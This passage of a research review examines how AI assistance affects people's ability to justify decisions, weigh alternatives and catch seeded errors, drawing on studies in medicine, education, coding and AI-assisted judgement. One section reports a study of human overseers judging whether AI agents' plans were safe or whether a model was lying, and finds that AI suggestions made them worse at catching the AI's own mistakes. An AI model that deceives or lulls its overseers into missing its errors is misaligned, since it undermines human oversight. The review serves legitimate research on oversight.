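A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5 told the students less. If it seldom mentioned coatings or sprays and the pages found through Google often did, the ChatGPT group would have had fewer points to remember, however hard they thought. Stadler and colleagues could not check this because they did not examine the search logs. Current assistants search the web and would probably mention more of the seven points, though readers might not retain them. The size of the gap in 2023 is therefore a poor guide to the gap that current assistants would produce.

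The experiment offers some evidence on whether to announce the test. Cruces and colleagues and Maier and colleagues warned participants about a follow-up and found no clear loss. Stadler and colleagues' students also knew about the test in advance, but the gap still appeared.

### Explaining the decision to someone else

A manager who asks "Why B?" already knows that the company needs the boxes within three weeks. A new colleague who has to place the next order doesn't, so the employee has to work out what to explain. The colleague can also ask questions, such as whether B's price includes delivery, which immediately reveal any gaps in the employee's knowledge. A written explanation doesn't allow for such questions, but people still have to give their reasons in a form that someone else can use.

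In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), Melumad and Yun tested written advice on a much larger scale, with seven experiments and 10,462 participants. In most of them, participants spent as long as they liked using either a language model or web search to learn about a practical topic, such as planting a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice to a friend. In *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (2025), Melumad reports that people who had used a language model wrote shorter, less factual and more generic advice.

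One experiment addressed the possibility that the two tools may supply different information. As Hedrih (2026) explains in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, 1,979 participants could type only one query, and all received the same prepared results. One condition presented the results as a series of linked websites and the other as a single summary in the style of ChatGPT. People who read the summary still developed shallower knowledge. Another experiment found the same difference when everyone used Google, but some saw ordinary links and others saw AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary of the results. These findings make it less likely that the sunscreen result was due only to what GPT-3.5 left out.

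Melumad reports that people using a chatbot still learned less than people using standard Google, even when the chatbot listed live web links alongside its answers. Once they had the summary, they had little motivation to read further. An assistant that attaches the three quotes to its comparison may therefore do little for an employee who never opens them.

In one experiment, Melumad and Yun also had 1,501 other people judge the advice without knowing which tool the writer had used. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), the evaluators rated the advice based on language models as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. Such ratings come close to what matters in practice, since a justification is often meant to satisfy somebody. But readers who know nothing about gardening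 can't tell whether the advice is correct, and a confident mistake may impress them.

These experiments are strong evidence that summaries lead people to write thinner explanations, but weaker evidence that people *couldn't* have written better ones. As Hedrih notes, participants who used language models spent less time learning and writing, put less thought into their advice, and were not paid according to its quality. Some may have known more than they bothered to write down. A justification test should give people an incentive to answer fully, for instance by paying them for correct reasons.

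Part of Melumad and Yun's scoring would also be wrong for justification. They treated more original advice as better and measured how much people's texts differed from one another. That may be sensible for gardening tips, but if option A is ruled out because it takes six weeks, every employee should give that reason, and an employee who gives a more unusual one is probably mistaken.

People who work with AI agents also have to explain actions they didn't take themselves. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, tested this with two versions of an agent that works in Excel. The baseline version made all its changes at once, then summarised them. The other, PISTA, paused at each important step, explained what it had done and why, showed the formula, and let the user ask questions or change only that step.

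Sixteen people, twelve of them graduate students and the rest finance professionals, did one task with each version. One task involved calculating prices with a lookup formula and summarising the distribution of costs. After each task, the researchers asked participants to explain aloud "what the agent did and why". They counted each time a participant did one of five things:

- mentioned a step the agent took or its outcome
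- explained the mechanism behind a change
- named a formula or a piece of logic
- said where the agent went wrong
- referred to a specific column, cell or value.

Explanations contained an average of 4.38 of these codes with PISTA and 2.94 with the baseline (p = 0.015). Participants completed 53% of the subtasks with PISTA and 50% with the baseline. As with the sunscreen, the explanations differed more clearly than the results of the work, but 16 people are far too few to show that the two versions were equally successful.

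It is less clear that PISTA's users understood more. PISTA had just explained each step to them, so some of the extra detail may have been repetition. Sabouri and colleagues do not mention closing the spreadsheet before asking for the explanation, so participants may also have been able to read parts of the answer off the screen. In addition, naming a formula counted as much as pointing out a mistake. Participants with the baseline version talked mostly about errors, which could be more useful to know for someone who has to answer for the spreadsheet. One participant said they trusted PISTA more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking its work.

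The wording of the question also matters. An employee could accurately explain what the assistant did with the three quotes (it compared the prices, removed the supplier that was too slow and picked the cheaper of the other two) without having considered whether that was a good way to choose. Asking "Why did you accept the result?" would focus on the employee's own decision.

### What would change your mind?

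This question asks people which facts their decision depends on. Suppose B's quote is $2,000 without shipping, and C's is $2,150 including delivery. An employee who understands the choice might answer, "I'd take C if B ended up costing more than $2,150, and A if we could wait six weeks." Researchers can check both conditions against the quotes, which is harder to do with a reason such as "good value". The employee also can't answer by repeating the assistant's recommendation, unless the assistant discussed when it would no longer apply.

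Even this answer doesn't show that the employee would have discovered B's shipping charge without help, because someone can know that a higher price would change the decision and still not notice that the price is wrong.

People can also give empty answers, such as "I'd change my mind if there were a better option", so researchers should ask for a specific fact and the choice it would lead to. Many decisions have no exact threshold like the $150, but people can still name conditions that would change their choice. A student who recommended the sunscreen to Paul could say that they would reconsider if he had damaged skin or wanted a spray. These are two of the seven points in Stadler and colleagues' list, and stating them as conditions shows that the student knows how they affect the advice.

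There is little evidence so far on how AI affects answers to this question, because experiments have mostly asked for reasons, advice or descriptions. The question would be easy to add to any of these experiments.

### What open answers reward besides understanding

Raters may favour people who express themselves well. An employee who says that B "optimises the trade-off between cost and lead time" may sound more competent than one who says "A's too slow and C's dearer", although the second has given more of the reasons. In a randomised experiment, natural eloquence should be about equal across the groups, so differences between individuals mostly add noise. They matter more when an employer uses the test to judge one person, especially someone working in a second language. An AI can also create a difference between the groups by supplying polished phrases for its users to repeat. A checklist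 such as Stadler and colleagues' reduces this problem because raters look for particular points rather than good prose.

Memory is harder to separate from understanding. An employee who has forgotten C's price by the next day may have weighed it carefully when placing the order, while another may remember every figure in the assistant's comparison without knowing why the delivery time mattered. Researchers can partly distinguish the two by asking for reasons twice, first from memory and then with the original quotes but without anything the AI wrote. Someone who does badly at first and well the second time had probably forgotten the details but can still work out what they mean. Someone who does badly both times can't justify the order even with the quotes in hand, which is a more serious problem. A good second answer is useful to a manager who wants a defence of the order, but it doesn't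 show that the employee had those reasons when placing it, because they may be reasoning through the decision for the first time.

If each relevant point earns credit, people who write more will tend to score higher. An employee who lists eight facts about the suppliers, including where C has its warehouse, could outscore one who gives only the deadline and the prices, which are enough to settle the choice. Researchers can set the same time limit for everyone, ask "Anything else?" the same number of times, and give most of the credit for the reasons that decided the matter. Adjusting the scores statistically for length can hide a real loss. If AI users write less because they have fewer reasons, the adjustment removes part of the effect that the study is trying to measure.

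Finally, people can often guess the reasons for a decision. Somebody who knows only that the company chose B could say that B probably had a good price and could deliver on time, which would earn some credit on a lenient scale. Researchers can find out how much credit guessing earns by giving the question to a few people who know the decision but did not work on it. If these outsiders score 3 out of 10 and the AI group scores 4, the AI group's answers show very little knowledge of the case. Asking about details of the person's own work makes guessing harder. So does asking why they rejected C, because an outsider wouldn't know that C had made an offer.

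## Asking users to name alternatives and the evidence against them

People can give true reasons for a decision without knowing what else they could have chosen. If an employee chose supplier B over A and C after an assistant wrote that B delivers on time at a good price, the employee can repeat both reasons to a manager. But C also delivers on time, so B's delivery time explains only why it was better than A. The reason to choose B over C was its price. A manager who asks only about B would accept both reasons without learning whether the employee knew how B compared with A and C.

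Researchers can find out by asking about the alternatives directly. They first ask users to list every option they could have chosen, including any they dropped early. Users then give the evidence for and against each option, including the one they chose. Finally, they say what would have reversed the choice. For the box order, a good set of answers would look like this:

| Supplier | Evidence for | Evidence against | When it would have won |
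|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cheapest | Takes six weeks, three too many | If the company could wait six weeks |
| B | Takes two weeks and costs $2,000 | A week slower than C, and shipping may cost extra | Chosen |
| C | Takes one week, and the price includes delivery | Costs $2,150 | If B's total came to more than $2,150 |

The evidence against B is the hardest part to fill in from the assistant's comparison, which recommended B and left out its shipping charge. An employee who remembers that C's price includes delivery might wonder whether B's does too. An employee who writes only that B is slower than C still knows that B isn't better in every respect.

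Researchers should collect the employee's list of alternatives before they name any supplier. If the employee forgets C, the researchers can then mention it and ask what counted against it. Employees should also get credit for suggesting options that the assistant never listed, such as ordering a few weeks' worth of boxes from C and the rest from A, because they have thought beyond the assistant's comparison. Asking everyone for a fixed number of alternatives encourages them to pad their lists when only two were serious.

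### How medical schools score alternatives

Doctors work with a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. They need evidence to rule conditions out as well as to settle on one, so many medical schools mark students on both. For example, evaluators using Southern Illinois University School of Medicine's form *Diagnosis Justification* (2022) rate from 0 to 3 whether the student considered an appropriate range of diagnoses. They separately rate how well the student used key findings, including the absence of expected symptoms, to argue for the final diagnosis. For weak answers, they can tick specific faults, such as reporting findings that the patient didn't have or being "overly focused on defending a single diagnosis". An employee who can argue for option B but can't discuss A or C has the same narrow focus.

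An appendix to Cianciolo, LaVoie and Parker's *Machine scoring of medical students' written clinical reasoning* (2021) contains a refined version of the rubric, under which students earn the top mark only if their list includes both the most likely and the most crucial diagnoses. "Crucial" presumably covers conditions that are unlikely but dangerous to miss. Many decisions outside medicine also involve options that are seldom the best choice but would be harmful to overlook.

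The scoring used by Staal, Waechter and colleagues (2023) in *Deliberate practice of diagnostic clinical reasoning* separates the evidence for a diagnosis from the evidence against it more clearly than either form does. They gave 121 medical students 10 or 11 simulated cases. In each case, students listed up to five diagnoses and marked findings as raising or lowering the probability of each one. Experts had prepared a scorecard of the links students should make. Students earned a point for each required link and lost half a point for each wrong one, so they couldn't gain by marking everything.

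The students marked findings as raising the probability of a diagnosis 7.7 times as often as lowering it. The imbalance was as large for wrong diagnoses as for correct ones, although Staal and colleagues had expected students to mark more evidence against the wrong ones. Some imbalance may be appropriate, since a typical case may contain more findings for a diagnosis than against it. But the scorecards showed that students missed much of the evidence against wrong diagnoses. These students had no AI advice to defend, so if AI users give few counterarguments, researchers should not assume that the AI is the cause.

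Students in that study could use textbooks and the internet and were encouraged to work in groups. The setting in Gallagher, Green and Talwalkar (2023), *Applying a validated scoring rubric to pre-clerkship medical students' standardized patient notes*, was much closer to an unaided follow-up. At Yale, 103 second-year students interviewed actors playing patients, then had ten minutes to write up one case without outside resources. A rubric from the University of Illinois gave up to 30 points each for the list of diagnoses, the justification and the record of the patient's history and examination, plus up to 10 for the proposed tests.

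Scoring the list and the justification separately showed weaknesses in each. Students averaged 1.21 out of 4 for the list and 1.60 for the justification on one case, and 1.80 and 1.65 on the other. The time limit may have lowered these scores. About 15% of students left the justification blank, and a blank answer earned the same 1 point as a poor one. A study of AI users should record blank answers separately, because a user who leaves one may have run out of time rather than had nothing to say.

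### The R-IDEA scale

Hospitals can also look for alternatives in the notes that doctors write anyway. Schaye, Miller and colleagues, in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, revised an older scale called IDEA to make its criteria more specific. They used the result, R-IDEA, to rate 252 hospital admission notes by 30 trainee doctors. The scale has four items and a maximum of 10 points:

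| Item | What earns points | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | One point each for risk factors, main complaint, time course and precise medical terms | 4 | 3.37 |
| Differential diagnosis | One point for an implied or vague list, two for an explicit list in order of priority | 2 | 0.99 |
| Explanation of the lead diagnosis | One point for one objective fact, two for two or more | 2 | 0.88 |
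| Explanation of alternatives | The same, for at least one alternative | 2 | 0.49 |

The doctors earned the fewest points for explaining alternatives. Schaye and colleagues think the doctors probably spent less time on this part, and that it doesn't require a fundamentally different skill. That seems plausible, because a busy doctor writing a note has little reason to explain every condition they ruled out. Doctors would probably explain more if asked directly. The scoring rules may also have contributed. If a fact had no clear link to a diagnosis, raters could count it towards the lead diagnosis or the alternatives, but not both.

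The scale is too lenient to test justification on its own. A doctor gets full marks for alternatives by explaining only one of them. The raters also checked whether a note showed reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate. A note counted as high-quality at 6 points, which a doctor could reach with a perfect summary and a well-ordered list of diagnoses, without giving a reason for any of them. So researchers should report the alternatives item separately instead of relying on the total.

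Scoring users' explanations of the alternatives separately from their explanation of the chosen option has been difficult to automate. In *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues (2025) combined the explanations of the lead diagnosis and the alternatives into one item because the AI models available to them had trouble distinguishing the two. Those models were small, with at most 345 million parameters, so this may no longer be a problem. But a combined score makes it harder to identify users who can defend only the option they chose.

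*Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers increasingly use R-IDEA to grade the reasoning of diagnostic AI systems also. Researchers could therefore score an AI's explanation and the user's later explanation on the same scale, to see whether the alternatives are the part of the explanation that users lose.

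### Saying where the evidence came from

Teachers face a similar task when they explain to a school psychologist why they think a pupil may have dyslexia or ADHD. In *Facilitating justification, disconfirmation, and transparency in diagnostic argumentation*, Bauer, Sailer and colleagues (2023) divide such explanations into three parts. Justification means evaluating the evidence for a conclusion. Disconfirmation means discussing alternatives, such as emotional stress instead of ADHD. Transparency means saying where the evidence came from, such as a test or a conversation with the parents. Their earlier research suggested that trainee teachers concentrate on justification and tend to leave out the other two.

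Transparency is especially useful when an AI has supplied some of the evidence. The employee might say, "I took the prices from the assistant's comparison and didn't open the quotes." The manager then knows where to look for a mistake, although the statement isn't a reason for choosing B. None of the medical rubrics above has a separate item for transparency.

Bauer and colleagues scored trainee teachers' explanations by checking each one for six pieces of supporting evidence, the sources of that evidence, and the six most relevant alternative diagnoses. This makes scoring easy, but someone could earn credit for disconfirmation by naming an alternative, such as emotional stress, without giving any evidence against it. A justification test should give separate credit for naming an alternative and for giving a correct reason to reject it.

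Bauer and colleagues also tested whether automated feedback could improve these explanations. In their experiment, 60 trainee teachers practised on six simulated pupils. Half received feedback from a language-processing algorithm that pointed out what their explanations lacked, and the others received an expert's solution. Everyone then explained two more cases without feedback. The group that had received tailored feedback connected the three parts more often, by 0.40 standard deviations (p = 0.03). Most of this difference came from linking evidence to its source, and links to alternative diagnoses increased only slightly. The statistical test also appears to treat each person's two explanations as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is. Still, researchers have rarely looked at alternatives after withdrawing an automated aid, as this experiment did. It measured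 what people had learned to do on new cases, but didn't test whether they could defend a decision that an AI had helped them make.

### Physicians with GPT-4

The best-known trial of AI assistance that scored the alternatives participants named is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). It recruited 50 US physicians in late 2023, 26 fully trained and 24 still in training, and randomly assigned half to use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus. Both groups could use their usual resources, such as Google or the medical reference site UpToDate, but the control group could not use language models. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. The cases had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training.

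For each case, the physicians filled in a structured reflection grid, a form that asks for almost everything in the supplier table. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in awarded points as follows:

- up to 1 point for each of three plausible diagnoses
- up to 2 points for the findings that support each diagnosis
- up to 2 points for the findings that oppose each diagnosis
- 2 points for the best final diagnosis, or 1 for a plausible or insufficiently specific one
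- up to 2 points for the next steps, such as further tests.

If the next steps share a single mark, as the published percentages suggest, the maximum is 19 points per case. Opposing evidence then accounts for 6 points and the final diagnosis for only 2, so a physician could get the diagnosis wrong and still score well by weighing the possibilities sensibly. Physicians earned no points for incorrect findings but lost none either, so they had no reason to hold back a guess, unlike under Staal and colleagues' scheme.

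The physicians completed 244 cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjusting for differences between physicians and cases, Goh and colleagues estimated a gain of 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4 to a gain of 8. The physicians with GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly more cases correctly or work significantly faster. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had refined, scored a median of 92%, significantly higher than the physicians without GPT-4.

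The physicians filled in the grid while GPT-4 was still open, so the trial measured their reasoning with assistance and doesn't show whether their own reasoning stayed intact. Since GPT-4's own answers scored 92%, a physician who copied them into the grid could have scored far higher than the control group, including on opposing evidence, without weighing anything. The actual scores suggest that few did so consistently, but they don't show what the physicians could have said an hour later. The main comparison also uses total scores, so a gain on one part of the grid could have hidden a loss on the evidence against each diagnosis.

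Goh and colleagues suggest that a chatbot might help more if it pointed out findings that don't fit the diagnoses under consideration. That could well improve the grid, but if the chatbot were still open, researchers would find it even harder to tell whether the opposing evidence came from the physician. They could solve this by closing GPT-4 after the final diagnosis, then giving both groups a blank grid and the original case description.

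Little later work fills this gap. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of AI and clinical reasoning and calls this the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning. That is probably too strong, because Sánchez selected the studies alone and did not aim to find them all. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial from March 2026 of how clinicians and AI can work together on diagnoses. But researchers do not appear to have run a trial yet in which they took the AI away and then asked physicians what else they had considered and why they had rejected it.

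### Does AI change which alternatives people consider?

Two studies from 2026 come close to this question, but both left the AI available while people answered, and neither asked people to name the options they had rejected and the evidence against them. *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (Choi, 2026) gave 29 people a dilemma about a company that knows of a product defect but hasn't fully disclosed it. Ten were not allowed to use AI, ten could use it if they wished, and nine had to use it. All of them said what the company should do, what the arguments against their position were, and whether there were other ways to view the problem. Three coders who didn't know who had used AI counted the distinct counterarguments and perspectives.

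The people who had to use AI gave an average of 2.30 perspectives, such as legal or technical ones, compared with 0.87 in each of the other groups. They gave 1.96 counterarguments, compared with 1.47 among those who couldn't use AI. With groups this small, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.8 fewer counterarguments to 1.8 more, so the study provides very little evidence about whether AI helps people argue against their own positions. Choi adds that the dilemma had a fairly clear answer, which left little room for counterarguments in any group.

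The larger number of perspectives is also hard to interpret. Choi recruited the three groups separately instead of assigning people at random, and participants may have copied perspectives that the AI had listed. The coding rules gave no points for actions, so "recall the product" and "investigate further first" would have scored nothing, although these are the alternatives a manager would have to choose between.

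The sepsis study is much larger and concerns real alternatives. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and physicians treating it must decide how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. Sivaraman and colleagues randomly assigned 228 critical care physicians to one of three kinds of AI advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician decided on four to six difficult cases, one of them without AI. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment for each case.

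One might expect a list of options to encourage physicians to compare them, while a single recommendation would encourage them to accept it. The results don't fit this well:

| Advice | Best-rated treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

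Physicians who were told which treatment to choose did significantly better than those who were told which options to avoid. No kind of advice made a significant difference compared with no advice, although recommending a treatment came close (p = 0.077).

Physicians who saw options to consider picked a listed treatment 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for physicians without AI. The list shifted their choices about as much when the advice was poor as when it was good. Physicians who saw options to avoid also tended to avoid good treatments when the AI wrongly warned against them. Having an AI name several alternatives evidently doesn't ensure that people weigh them.

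By contrast, many physicians who received a poor recommendation chose something close to it but better, for instance by keeping the suggested amount of fluid and changing the drugs. Sivaraman and colleagues think that disagreeing with the recommendation made physicians reconsider the case. Physicians' own reports give this some support. When asked after each case, those with a single recommendation were more likely than the others to say that the AI had made them second-guess their plan. In written comments, however, only seven physicians said that the AI had made them think harder, five of whom had seen a single recommendation. The researchers also added the analysis of these adjustments after collecting the data. A simpler possibility is that the recommendations, though often wrong, were close enough to the best treatment to need only a small correction.

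We can't tell from the physicians' reports which explanation is right, because people don't always know how advice has affected them. The physicians chose each treatment from a list of 14 to 16 and never had to name an alternative or say what ruled it out. After each decision, the researchers could have hidden the list and the advice, then asked for the next-best treatment and the finding that counted against it. They could then have seen whether the physicians who made better decisions had also thought more about the alternatives.

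## Testing whether users can spot errors

An employee who can defend choosing supplier B over A and C may still not notice that the assistant's comparison left out a shipping charge. To test whether people notice such mistakes, researchers usually plant one, called a seeded error, so that they know exactly what there is to find.

Researchers can plant an error in the AI's advice before the decision or in the finished work afterwards. To test the advice, they could give employees a comparison of suppliers A and B that leaves out the shipping charge, and count how many order from B. To test the finished work, they could wait until an employee has placed the order and written a memo about it, then change A's delivery time in the memo from six weeks to two, close the assistant and ask the employee what is wrong.

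Errors in the advice test whether people catch mistakes in time, which is an overseer's job. But people can still consult the assistant and the quotes at that stage, so they can catch an error by checking and forget the details an hour later. To test what people have retained, the errors must be in the finished work.

### Errors in the finished work

Oertel and colleagues ran the clearest experiment of this kind, with 35 students, academics and professional programmers. They prepared three small Java tasks: removing a line break from the end of a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. Each participant wrote one program alone, wrote another with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition and tested whether the submitted programs worked.

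The researchers then inserted errors by hand, such as a number off by one, a reversed condition or a plus swapped for a minus, so that the code still compiled but no longer worked correctly. They put four errors in each program that a participant had produced and five in the unseen program they had supplied. The numbers differed so that participants couldn't stop searching once they had reached an expected number. Participants went through all three programs without the chatbot or any other resources and marked whatever they thought was wrong.

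| | Self-written code | Code written with the chatbot | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Finds that participants put down to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

Oertel and colleagues summarize this as 11% more errors found in self-written code than in chatbot code, in 20% less time. The 11% is relative, and the absolute difference is 8.5 percentage points, or about one extra error for every three programs. The gap looks larger when measured by errors missed, at 20% in the chatbot code and 11.5% in the self-written code.

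The researchers' statistical test used the time spent per error found, which combines speed and success. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, this was 32.5 seconds for self-written code and 41.6 seconds for chatbot code (p = 0.043). The 95% interval for the reduction with self-written code runs from about 1% to 38%, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. People can also get a better score by giving up early. Someone who finds one error in 20 seconds and stops scores better than someone who finds all four in two minutes. Testing the number of errors found and the time spent separately would be better.

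Including an unseen program was valuable because it helped show whether finding 80% of the errors took knowledge of the original program or just an ability to read Java. Participants did much better on the code they had worked on with the chatbot than on the unseen code, so they had evidently retained a good deal from that work.

### Remembering the original or seeing what is wrong

After the search, the researchers asked participants whether they had found each error because they remembered the original code. The answers suggest that participants found more errors in their own code only because they remembered it. They found roughly half of all the errors in their own code by remembering and a little over a third in other ways. In the chatbot's code, they found about a quarter by remembering and half in other ways.

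Someone who remembers a line of code doesn't need to reason about it, so this doesn't mean that people reason worse about code they wrote themselves. But it does show a weakness in the method. An error inserted afterwards changes something the person has already seen, so they can find it just by remembering the original. An employee who remembers reading "six weeks" will notice that the memo now says "two weeks", even if they have no idea why the delivery time mattered.

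The missing shipping charge is different because the employee never saw a comparison that included it and can find the mistake only by checking the figures against the quotes. A good test would therefore include both kinds of error. An employee who notices the altered delivery time but not the missing charge has remembered the comparison but not checked it against the quotes.

The gap could well be larger with current tools. The participants' chatbot ran on Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model that failed the grading task on every first attempt when the researchers gave it only the task description. Many participants must have had to read and repair its code, and they learned something about the program by doing so. Someone whose agent gets everything right the first time has less reason to read the code. The programs were also short, and several participants said they would expect a bigger difference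 in larger ones.

### Errors in the AI's advice

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, planted errors in writing advice. Students in a data science course at a US university had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for analysing educational data. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for improving it. Four were sound. The other four each had a different flaw, by design:

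- an invented or misapplied theory, with fictitious references
- a source of data that had nothing to do with the proposal
- an illogical interpretation of possible results
- a structure unsuited to a proposal.

The researchers checked 152 of the suggestions by hand, and 147 were as intended. They randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion and 64 to do the same and write a brief reason for each choice.

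Students who didn't have to give reasons accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions and 81% of the sound ones. Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions and 86% of the sound ones. Having to give reasons made students reject more bad advice without rejecting more good advice. Researchers who ask for reasons during a task therefore change the behaviour they are studying. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from writing reasons and how much from spending more time on each suggestion. Being asked for a reason may also have led students to suspect that some suggestions were faulty.

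The written reasons show that people can reject a flawed suggestion without finding the flaw. Of the students who rejected the invented theory, 24 said that it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Only 14 students mentioned that it might not be true. Someone who rejects a fabricated source because it disagrees with them would presumably accept one that agrees. Researchers should therefore ask people what is wrong with a suggestion and give credit only for the right answer. Oertel and colleagues similarly had participants mark the exact place of each error.

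### Why catches and false alarms belong together

An employee who rejects every AI recommendation will catch every error without needing to understand any of them. The share of errors caught therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound advice that the same people wrongly rejected. The false-alarm rate also means little on its own, because someone who accepts everything will never reject good advice.

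Psychologists combine the two in a measure of sensitivity called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). It comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that each item gives a person some impression of how suspicious it is. Flawed items seem more suspicious on average than sound ones, but the two overlap, and people reject whatever exceeds their personal threshold. The measure expresses how far apart the two averages are, in standard deviations:

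d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at 0, lower percentages negative and higher ones positive. The students who didn't have to give reasons caught 35% of the flawed suggestions (100 − 65) and wrongly rejected 19% of the sound ones (100 − 81). Those who gave reasons caught 59% and wrongly rejected 14%.

Without reasons: d′ = z(0.35) − z(0.19) ≈ −0.39 + 0.88 ≈ 0.5

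With reasons: d′ = z(0.59) − z(0.14) ≈ 0.23 + 1.08 ≈ 1.3

A d′ of 0 would mean that students rejected flawed and sound suggestions equally often. According to signal detection theory, students with a d′ of 0.5 who saw one flawed and one sound suggestion side by side would pick out the flawed one about 64% of the time, and students with a d′ of 1.3 would do so about 82% of the time.

Suppose instead that the students who gave reasons had become more suspicious of every suggestion. They might still have caught 59% of the flawed suggestions, as the real students did, but wrongly rejected 40% of the sound ones. Their d′ would then be about 0.5, the same as when students gave no reasons.

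The figures of 0.5 and 1.3 are approximate because they pool all the students in a group. If some students reject suggestions much more readily than others, the pooled figure will be lower than a typical student's own d′. Calculating d′ for each student is difficult with only four flawed and four sound suggestions, because many students will have caught all or none of the flaws, and z is infinite at 0% and 100%. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each student's number of catches and 1 to the number of flawed suggestions, and to do the same for false alarms and sound suggestions. Tao and colleagues avoided the problem by fitting a single statistical model to all 1,032 decisions, and confirmed that having to give reasons had a different effect on flawed suggestions than on sound ones (p < .001).

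d′ is harder to calculate when people search a finished document, as Oertel and colleagues' participants did. It requires a false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct places that people marked as errors, but Oertel and colleagues reported the share of markings that were wrong. A program has no obvious number of correct places, although researchers could count its lines. In a test of the box order, researchers could avoid this difficulty by listing ten statements from the memo and asking the employee to mark each one as right or wrong.

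### How an average can hide a loss

Researchers can miss a serious loss in people's ability to catch errors if they report only how often people were right. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a model was lying. Some people answered alone, while others saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model in random order, each with a short explanation. For each question, the researchers used the most common answer among three people.

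Overall accuracy was 62.5% without help and 61.7% with it, which looks as though the help made almost no difference. The picture changes when one separates the questions that Sonnet itself answered correctly from those it got wrong:

| | Sonnet right (65.3% of questions) | Sonnet wrong (34.7%) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without help | about 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| People with help | about 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |

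With help, people gained 7.3 points on the questions that Sonnet got right and lost 16.1 on those it got wrong. Because there were almost twice as many of the former, the two nearly cancelled out:

0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8

Overall accuracy can rise even while accuracy falls on the questions the AI gets wrong, so a company that looked only at the total would conclude that the tool was working. In a test of another kind of help, Google's Gemini model split each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

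Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so the results don't establish that the help caused the loss. Differences between the people who answered with and without help might explain some of the loss. The researchers also sorted the questions by the answers the models gave on their own, not by the suggestions people saw, and the two may sometimes have differed. Still, both kinds of help showed the same pattern, and a loss of 16 points is large.

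People may have become worse at recognising errors or more inclined to agree with the AI. The results for the safety of agents' plans suggest that a greater inclination to agree played a part. People without help recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, while people with Sonnet's suggestions recognised 81.2% but did better on the safe plans. People who became more willing to call any plan safe would show this pattern. Calculating d′ for each condition would help to separate the two explanations.

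Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, made the split part of their design. They chose ten puzzles per participant so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. They then reported how often people agreed with the correct answers and how often they replaced a wrong answer with the correct one, which they call error recovery. In one experiment, 100 people solved visual puzzles in which they had to infer the missing panel of a pattern, 80 of them with an AI. In another, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. There were 20 people in each condition. The clearest contrasts were these:

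| Task | What people saw besides the AI's answer | Agreed with correct answers | Recovered from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| LSAT logic | Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| LSAT logic | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% |

On the visual puzzles, people given explanations accepted more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, as they would if the explanations had only made them more trusting. But across the four kinds of AI support, the differences in recovery narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055), and the differences in agreement were well short of it (p = .210). With 20 people in each condition and four wrong answers per person, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, so it doesn't settle whether explanations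 hid errors. The wrong answers in the two conditions compared here also came from different AI models, and some may have been easier to recognise than others.

On the LSAT questions, people who saw explanations did better both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so they weren't just trusting it more. Cohen and colleagues report that recovery differed significantly across conditions (p < .001), but they give the same test statistic for recovery and overall accuracy, which may be a copying mistake.

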